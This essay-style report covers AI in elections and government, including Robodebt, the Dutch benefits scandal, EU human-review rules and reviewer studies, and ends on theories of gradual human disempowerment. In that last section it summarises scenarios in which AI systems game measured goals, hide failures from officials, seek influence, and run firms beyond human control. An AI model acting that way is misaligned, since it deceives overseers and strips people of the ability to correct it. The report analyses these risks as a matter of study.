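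Somebody also has to choose the questions in voting advice tools such as Kieskompas and StemWijzer and decide how to weigh them. But users can see the questions and compare their answers with each party's positions. With a chatbot, the weighing happens inside the model and may change from one conversation to the next. A chatbot can avoid this weighing by declining to recommend a party, though its description of the parties may still favour some of them.

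### Compared with campaigns and the media

Without chatbots, voters would still rely on news reports, friends, advertisements and feeds that may favour angry posts, and campaigns would still try to mislead them. In Gardner's test, only about 5% of answers contained a clear factual error. Local and regional news made up 17% of the sources that the AI services cited, and campaign websites less than 5%. A voter who would otherwise have seen only advertisements could well be better informed after using a chatbot.

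Chatbots may also bring people's political views closer together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that, in an experiment with a representative US sample, conversations with AI reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, an effect that lasted a month. But a chatbot that moves millions of people towards the centre is still moving them in one direction, and they may not agree that this is an improvement.

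In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 46% of Americans expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 20% thought it was easy to check whether AI-generated information is accurate.

Persuasion is also likely to have smaller effects outside experiments, because participants in these studies were paid to take part, whereas voters can leave the chat at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. However, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A voter who asks a general assistant a question does not expect a campaign pitch and may be less on guard.

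Other media can also push many people one way, and with larger effects than the chatbot in the example, which raises A's share by 0.1 percentage points. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 points in the towns that received it. But Fox News broadcast the same programmes to everyone, so rivals could answer them and viewers could learn which side the channel favoured. A chatbot's lean is spread over millions of private conversations, and a voter who sees only one of them is unlikely to notice it.

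## Automated decisions in government and the limits of human review

People mostly deal with the state through small administrative decisions, such as whether they qualify for a benefit or must repay some of it. Officials increasingly leave these decisions to software, and a program that handles every case repeats any mistake for everyone in the same situation.

Such a mistake can amount to a policy. Suppose the law bases a benefit on what people earn each fortnight, but the program uses their yearly earnings divided by 26. This makes no difference to people with steady jobs, but it puts people with seasonal work under a different benefit rule, which no legislature passed. An official who approves one of these decisions doesn't choose that rule and may not know it exists. Australia ran a program much like this for more than four years.

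### Robodebt

Australians on welfare had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on them. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with yearly income figures from the tax office to find overpayments as far back as 2010–11. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, relied heavily on "income averaging". If the figures differed and the person sent no further evidence, the program treated them as having earned the same amount every fortnight.

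A worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and receive a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. The worker earned nothing while on the benefit, so the full A$7,800 was due. But the tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be A$200. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a bill for A$5,200 that the worker doesn't owe.

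Officials had used averaging before, but staff had usually investigated each case first. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier.

The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). It collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about A$2,000 each. The next government, which had a political interest in blaming its predecessor, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The later inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

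Many people complained, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging, as well as several inquiries by oversight agencies. However, the first tier of the tribunal did not publish its decisions, and the department did not appeal them. Each ruling therefore helped one person without changing the program. An appeal could have produced a public judgment on averaging itself.

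That judgment came only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which existed partly to catch such failures. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that this kind of averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the problem.

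Robodebt was therefore only partly unintended. Officials chose the rule and kept it despite warnings, even if none of them set out to bill hundreds of thousands of people for money they didn't owe.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and have to pay part of the cost themselves. NL Times (2020) reports that from 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. If childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, but the parents paid only €900 of the remaining €1,000, the tax authority could reclaim the whole €9,000 instead of asking for the missing €100.

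Officials used a statistical model to help decide which applications to check. The model, trained on earlier cases, gave each application a risk score and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials checking a high-scoring application received no information about why the model had flagged it. Other families came under suspicion independently of the model, because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency.

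The authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters, according to Bouwmeester's *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned, and whose debt rose from €30,000 to €170,000 because of penalties. Their two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though this figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

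Parents had trouble complaining because the authority often gave them no reasons, so they didn't know which mistake to correct or deny. When parents went to court, independent judges repeated the authority's error in case after case, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the affair. The government resigned the following month. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), a second inquiry found that officials had come to care more about preventing fraud than about helping people, while digitisation and budget cuts left less help for those who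 struggled with forms. The inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again.

Both systems were much simpler than today's AI. Anyone could have found Robodebt's error by checking a few payslips with a calculator, and the harshest part of the Dutch policy was a legal rule that officials and judges applied themselves. The scandals show that a government can apply a bad rule to many people for years, even when the rule is easy to understand and the victims are complaining, but they are not evidence of what a language model would do in a benefits office.

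### Language models in politics and law-making

Ministers and the people who write laws have since begun using language models, although far more use has been announced than documented. In 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small firms were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. Later that year Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, for example on what others had done.

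Ministers in different countries who consult the same few models may all start from the same list of options, although neither case shows a chatbot deciding a policy.

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to draft an ordinance about stolen water meters, and revealed this only after the council had passed it unanimously.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the US Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had set up to cut spending, had built an AI tool to find regulations to abolish. Removing half of some 200,000 federal regulations was still only a plan, but the housing department had reportedly already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the paper that the tool had misread the law several times. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the transportation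 department planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which gives outsiders a chance to catch such errors, but few outsiders could read thousands of proposals at once.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a new office would use AI to draft laws, review existing ones and track their effects. Officials expected this to make law-making up to 70% faster.

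In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI "minister" called Diella, which had begun that January as a government chatbot. Firstpost reports that responsibility for awarding public contracts would gradually move from ministries to Diella to prevent favouritism. According to Fortune (2025), opposition members banged on their tables and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Tirana Times reports that a person remained legally in charge, because the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella.

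Over a year later, the government still described Diella's role in contracts as a future one. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a November 2026 page from the government's Media and Information Agency, Rama says that work on the new electronic procurement system is about to start and that Diella is "being prepared" for it. According to the page, humans will continue to make the decisions.

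Prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella over claims that senior officials rigged contracts, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Those contracts did not cover Diella's development. Still, the investigation points to a weakness in the plan, because an official who can no longer favour a company when bids arrive might still do so by influencing how the system scores them.

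### Reasons that citizens can know

If an AI system awarded contracts or stopped benefits, the people affected would want to know why. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that in a democracy the government also owes an explanation to citizens in general. His publicity requirement, which MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises, holds that people must be able to find out how those in power govern them and to challenge it if necessary, even when that power is used well. If a model stops payments only to people who are cheating, but nobody can establish this, citizens have to take the government's word for it.

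The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk gives a recent example in *Beyond Transparency*. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and would cancel the visas of students it identified. About six weeks later, 1,400 visas had reportedly been cancelled. According to Pamuk, the government gave the students no evidence or reasons and did not explain how it was using AI to decide. The public therefore could not judge whether the tool was finding supporters of terrorism or critics of a government.

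One reply is that human bureaucracies are opaque too. An official may refuse an application out of prejudice and record a respectable reason, perhaps without noticing the prejudice. Software is in some ways easier to examine, because an auditor can run the same application twice with only the nationality changed. The two scandals also support this reply, because the secrecy came from officials rather than complicated mathematics. Officials kept Robodebt's legal problem from the public and sent Dutch parents demands without reasons.

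Pamuk accepts that people already depend on officials in this way but thinks automation makes it worse. People can argue their case with an official in person, and an official's reasons are more likely to make sense to them. Suppose a model refuses a residence permit, and the applicant learns that another €2,000 in the bank would have changed the result. The applicant now knows what to do next, but not whether the €2,000 should matter. People who follow such advice also make the model's pattern look more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.

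Publishing the model's technical details wouldn't help most citizens either, and would leave them dependent on experts. Pamuk proposes that governments justify the system as a whole by explaining in ordinary language who benefits, who bears the burdens and who is responsible. For Robodebt, this would have meant explaining how many debts were likely to be wrong and why welfare recipients should have to disprove them. A government could answer such questions about a model whose calculations nobody can follow, if it had tested the model properly. The comparison with human officials therefore weakens the case for banning opaque models outright, but it doesn't excuse a government from giving reasons.

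### What European law requires

Laws often try to keep automated decisions accountable by requiring human review, meaning that a person must check, approve or be able to overrule a system's decision. The European Union has two main rules of this kind.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

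Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a public body can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities say the employee must have the competence and authority to change the decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

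Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets welfare or a job, so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

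None of these duties applies yet. The rules for systems used in areas such as welfare and hiring were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Used in areas such as welfare, policing, hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
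| Intended for public authorities and already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last date moves earlier if anyone significantly changes the system's design. A welfare office that installs a system in 2027 and makes no such change could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably not count as AI under the Act. The Dutch risk model probably would, because it learned from past cases.

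The Act also makes the provider responsible for much of the work of addressing automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A software company can warn reviewers about it, but their employer sets their workload and deadlines. Article 26 requires employers to give reviewers necessary training, authority and support, but neither article specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

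### Do reviewers catch errors?

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the job. Green argues that people mostly cannot, and that the policies do harm as a result. A system that would be unacceptable on its own becomes acceptable once a person has the final say, even if that person rarely corrects it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green would instead require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of review works. The public could examine and reject both arguments.

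Several experiments support the first part of this argument. In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that people who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but still significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Their departures from the score therefore made their predictions less accurate overall.

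Reviewers may also step in at the wrong moments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Participants were also more willing to use an algorithm if a person could adjust its output, which fits Green's concern that review makes faulty systems easier to accept. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

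Judges overrule algorithms fairly often. In one trial covered by the *Man and machine* review, they followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

People can make decisions worse by overruling an algorithm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Overrides can also bring back biases that the algorithm was supposed to reduce. *Man and machine* cites research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) in which a defendant's race helped to predict when judges would depart from a recommended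 sentence.

The evidence on other officials is thinner. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight relies on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Green's argument is therefore more convincing as a challenge to the assumption that review works than as proof that it always fails, and the success of some judges suggests that conditions matter.

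### When review can work

Suppose a benefits program makes 10,000 decisions a week and 3% of them, or 300, are wrong. Ten reviewers work 35 hours each, which gives them 2.1 minutes per decision. They correct 40% of the errors, or 120, but also overturn 2% of the correct decisions, or 194. After review, 374 decisions are wrong, up from 300.

In general, if e is the share of decisions that are wrong, h the share of errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of correct decisions that they overturn, review reduces errors only if

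h/w > (1 − e)/e

If 3% of decisions are wrong, reviewers have to be more than 32 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one for review to fix more errors than it introduces. This ratio rises as a system makes fewer errors, so review becomes harder to do well as the system improves.

An office can make review easier by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. For example, a program might flag the least certain 10% of its decisions, and those might contain half of its errors.

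| | Review all decisions | Review the least certain tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per decision | 2.1 | 21 |
| Errors fixed | 120 | 60 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 194 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 374 | 257 |

The table assumes that reviewers are no more accurate when they have ten times as long, so the real benefit could be larger. But they never see the 150 errors in decisions the program was confident about. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on appointing competent people. An office could also send reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions, to at least estimate how many are wrong.

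More time helps only if reviewers have something to check the decision against. A Robodebt reviewer who saw only the yearly income and the resulting debt would have found the arithmetic correct and needed payslips or a call to the employer to discover the mistake. The best judges in the bail study also seem to have relied on outside information. Having reviewers reach a provisional decision before they see the system's answer can protect their independence, though this takes longer and saves less work.

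Reviewers also need to be able to reject a recommendation without being put at a disadvantage. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that makes recommendations to caseworkers, who officially have the final say. The paper describes a possible failure in which caseworkers are short of time and must write a report whenever they disagree with Avola, and quality assurance staff then check that report. Agreeing would take less work and attract less attention. The paper does not measure how often this happens. An office could reduce the risk by checking a sample of agreements as closely as it checks disagreements.

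Records of overrides can reveal faults that no reviewer could find in a single case. If reviewers keep cancelling debts for seasonal workers, the rule is probably wrong. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is really checking. To find out, an office could slip in some cases that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons.

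Someone with the power to suspend the rule also has to read the records. Australia's tribunal members had time to examine a case, could ask for payslips, and repeatedly used their authority to cancel debts. The department complied with their rulings but kept sending letters to everyone else.

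## How people could lose influence over the economy and the state step by step

Australians eventually ended Robodebt because they could challenge it in court and ministers could shut it down. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, such corrections would stop working if AI systems did so much of the work of the economy, culture and the state that people could no longer change what these institutions do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the argument in detail.

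### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why governments, markets and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. First, people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas need people to believe and repeat them. This need may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it.

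AI could reduce the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. An AI system that can do almost any mental work leaves them fewer tasks to move to. Firms that keep a person in charge of every decision will be slower than rivals that let AI decide. Expectations can speed up the change. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, employers run short of staff and have more reason to automate.

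Wages may rise at first, because when AI does part of a job, the remaining part can become more valuable if the job can't be finished without it. But once few such tasks remain, many people compete for them, which can push wages down. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. So rising pay in the early years would not refute the hypothesis.

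Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. Suppose a government can spend 10 on schools that raise people's earnings by 40. With a tax rate of 40% it gets 16 back, so even a selfish government would build the schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schools raise earnings by only 10, the government gets back 4 and loses 6. It will then build them only if voters can force it to or officials want to anyway. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. This limits what a ruler can order, but automated weapons and surveillance might remove that limit.

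Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. An ideology that ruins its followers usually declines with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and interpreted most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

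AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing what institutions already reward, including poor proxies such as clicks. A loss of influence in one area can cause losses in others. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which can bring them looser rules and higher profits.

A remedy for people's lost influence over the economy can weaken their influence over the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an allowance, people can still buy what they need. But they now depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

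Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end states. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Absolute disempowerment is far worse, but it also requires much stronger assumptions, including that governments fail to protect even basic needs.

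### What oil states show

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether governments neglect people they don't need. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments get most of their income from selling a resource rather than taxing citizens' work. Such a government can pay its police and buy the loyalty of powerful families without taxpayers' money. Citizens who pay little tax also have less reason to demand a say in government. Kulveit and colleagues expect income from AI to have a similar effect.

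Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. Michael Ross found that oil wealth makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies, especially since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Good institutions can evidently survive this kind of income, though not always. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered a large oil field in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while depending on oil revenue, but its democracy later collapsed.

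People in oil states don't necessarily live badly. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments spend much of the oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Many citizens there are comfortable but have little political influence, which is closer to relative than absolute disempowerment.

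AI also differs from oil in ways that make it look more worrying. A ruler with oil still needs people to staff the army and the ministries, and sells the oil to countries whose economies run on human work. If AI replaced workers everywhere, rulers might need neither the staff nor the foreign workers. Unlike an oil field, though, an AI company can move some of its profits and computers abroad. A government that relied on taxes from such companies might be less able to ignore its citizens than an oil state, or it might answer to the companies instead.

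### Christiano's measured goals and Critch's automated firms

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described part of this process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes measurable goals easier to achieve but helps less with goals that are hard to measure. Suppose a city rewards an AI system for reducing reported crime and making residents feel safe. At first, the easiest way to do both is to prevent crime. A more capable system might find it easier to discourage reports and hide police failures.

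Officials who notice an AI system exploiting gaps in a measure can change the measure, but the new one has gaps too, and the system keeps getting better at finding them. In time, the officials also rely on AI for the information they would need to spot a problem. Christiano thought that people could lose any real ability to steer society through this process while most indicators looked good. He added that some systems might learn to seek influence because it helps them score well, and that many could then fail at the same time in a crisis.

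Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate management because software makes faster and more profitable decisions. Automated companies then prefer to trade with one another because human negotiators would slow them down. Mines, builders, power companies and factories eventually form what Critch calls a production web, which can supply itself without human workers or customers. Its companies no longer need to keep people healthy or satisfied, and they gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland.

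In Christiano's scenario, people might not notice the loss because the information that should warn them would be distorted. In Critch's, noticing might not be enough, because if one company slows down to protect people, another takes over its business. The outcome is therefore about the same whichever company behaves well, which matches Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposed test for structural risk. Kulveit and colleagues add the state and culture, which might have corrected the economy in the other two accounts.

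The scenarios also call for different remedies. Systems that pursued people's real goals would prevent most of what Christiano describes. They might not prevent Critch's outcome if each system served only its own company, although owners who cared about clean water could tell their systems to protect it. Critch has since estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result. This is a personal judgement, and nobody has the data to calculate such a figure.

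### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that these scenarios treat society as passive. They include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas new technologies have usually also provoked opposition that slowed or redirected them. Jedlička therefore looks for social mechanisms that could change the course of a gradual process.

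As in a bank run, people act on what they fear will happen, so they may respond to AI before it takes their jobs. Some might organise against AI, while others whose income depends on it organise to defend it. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, and others will resent being steered by machines. Early technical and legal choices can be hard to undo, and they will differ between countries. The European Union has strong labour protections and China's government controls companies tightly, so AI will probably spread differently there than in the United States.

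Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before such AI exists, and might prevent it from being built. People's smooth, worldwide loss of influence would then be only one of many possible futures, alongside strict regulation, civil conflict and sharp differences between countries.

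There is some historical support for this. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios may use AI.

But the same cases can support the hypothesis. The writers won partly because studios still needed scripts from them. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. Resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist, so early success is weak evidence of later success. Differences between countries may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries where people have the least influence could end up with the strongest economies. That would require AI-run economies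 to be much more productive than those that limit AI, and governments to fail to agree on common limits.

Jedlička accepts that people could still lose control permanently, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. The critique gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it does not show that people would win the conflict that replaced it.

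### Owners and voters keep the legal power

AI systems cannot vote, and the law does not let them own companies. Shareholders who dislike what an automated firm does can replace its software, and voters who dislike what an automated ministry does can elect someone who will shut it down. Political influence also does not depend only on work. Retired people have much of it in most democracies because so many of them vote.

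Pensioners are an encouraging example, but they live in societies that still need workers, and those workers expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how well votes alone would protect people if the economy needed hardly any human workers.

People who own wealth can still lose influence if other people's wealth grows faster. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose ordinary savers own 90% of a country's wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while the founders of AI companies own the other 10% and it grows by 15%. After 24 years, the savers are three times as rich as before but own only half of the total. They could avoid this by buying shares in AI companies, so the example applies mainly if those companies stay private or their founders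 keep the voting rights. Influence would then pass to other people rather than to machines.

A more serious difficulty is that legal power only helps people who know how to use it. A minister can refuse to sign a bill, but has little independent basis for refusing if AI systems wrote it, predicted its effects and explained the existing law. A shareholder who wants a company to act differently may depend on the company's own AI systems to find out whether it has changed.

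Governments have broken up monopolies and nationalised whole industries, so people can take back a great deal of economic power when they are determined to. This is a strong objection to any claim that people will inevitably lose influence, but it is weaker once officials and owners can no longer judge the advice they receive.

### AI on the side of the public

AI could also give people more influence. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could have a chatbot check the lease, and thousands of tenants could use AI agents to negotiate together. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining.

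How much this helps depends on what people can still withhold. Suppose a worker produces 100 for an employer who cannot replace them, and could earn 40 elsewhere. If the two split the gain from working together evenly, the wage is 70. Now suppose software can do the same job for 50. The employer will then pay at most 50, and an even split gives the worker 45. A perfect negotiator could raise the wage to 50, but not back to 70. If the software costs less than 40, the employer will not match what the worker can earn elsewhere.

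Employers can also buy AI negotiators, and theirs would probably be better. People may be in a stronger position in politics, because a vote keeps its legal value when software gets cheaper. While citizens still have economic leverage as well as votes, they could use AI to follow legislation, coordinate across a country and obtain rules that protect them. But they would need assistants that work for them, and most people now get their assistants from a few companies with interests of their own.

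### If people are happy to delegate

Some people might welcome much of this. Human officials start wars, take bribes and let bad programs run for years. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People already let pilots and surgeons make life-and-death decisions, and few feel disempowered by it. If AI systems became better at governing than any official, insisting on human decisions could lead to avoidable deaths.

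Comparing reliance on AI to reliance on a surgeon leaves out that a patient can find another surgeon if the care gets worse, and that a medical board can ban a bad one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset the goals that decide its future. On this view, people who delegate a task keep control as long as they can later change the goal or take the task back.

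Being able to revise these arrangements matters even to people who don't want to govern, because their values may change. A society that had handed its laws to a perfectly obedient system in 1850 might have instructed it to deny women the vote. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a similar point about systems that keep following the values of the time they were built. The case for delegation is therefore much stronger when people can revise the arrangement than when it is permanent. People who think self-government is part of a good life will have a further objection to delegation, however much it improves public services.

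### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 of the experts reported expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers harmful delegation of key decisions and AI decisions that reduce human control.

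For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or lasting authoritarian rule across the world. They did this once assuming that nobody would introduce further safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would take affordable measures.

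With such measures in place, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from loss of human agency at between 5% and 10% on average. This risk was not among the five they rated most severe if no further safeguards were added, or among the five they most often chose as a top concern. Concentration of power in a few hands was on both lists, and the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophe without further safeguards.

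The loss-of-agency category includes both people who rely too heavily on a chatbot and societies that can no longer govern themselves, and a large enough financial loss would count as catastrophic even if nobody lost influence. The figure for this category is therefore not a forecast of gradual disempowerment. Five years is also short for a gradual process. One expert worried that people would neglect the risk during the years when they could do most about it. Another estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards and 5% with them, reasoning that cheap safeguards rarely address gradual disempowerment.

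Saeri and colleagues note that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also suggest that people may find slow social change harder to picture on this scale than an attack, which could have lowered the ratings for loss of agency.

### White-collar jobs that never appeared

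Employment data are a more direct test of whether the economy needs people less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. RAISE US, a nonprofit backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, helps workers prepare for an economy with AI (The Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026).

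The study found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs.

AI is only a possible cause. Many companies hired too many office workers during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply from 2022, which made expansion more expensive. In April 2023, ChatGPT was less than five months old and could do few office jobs reliably, so AI probably explains little of the early decline, though it could explain more of what happened later. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

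Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be evidence only that employers need some kinds of workers less, not that the government had become less responsive to them. Demand for workers could also shift to other occupations. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though roughly 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

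The way the jobs disappeared still matters for Jedlička's critique, because slow hiring could weaken workers' position without provoking much resistance. Hundreds of colleagues laid off on the same day share a grievance, but graduates who get no reply to their applications may never meet one another. Slow hiring would also leave fewer junior staff to become the experts who might later check what AI systems do.

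### Telling dependence from permanent loss

Job numbers alone are not enough to tell whether people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of income that goes to workers, AI's share of the economy, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of laws. The table combines some of these measures with signs that follow from the rest of the argument. Each could have a harmless cause, so only several appearing together would be convincing evidence.

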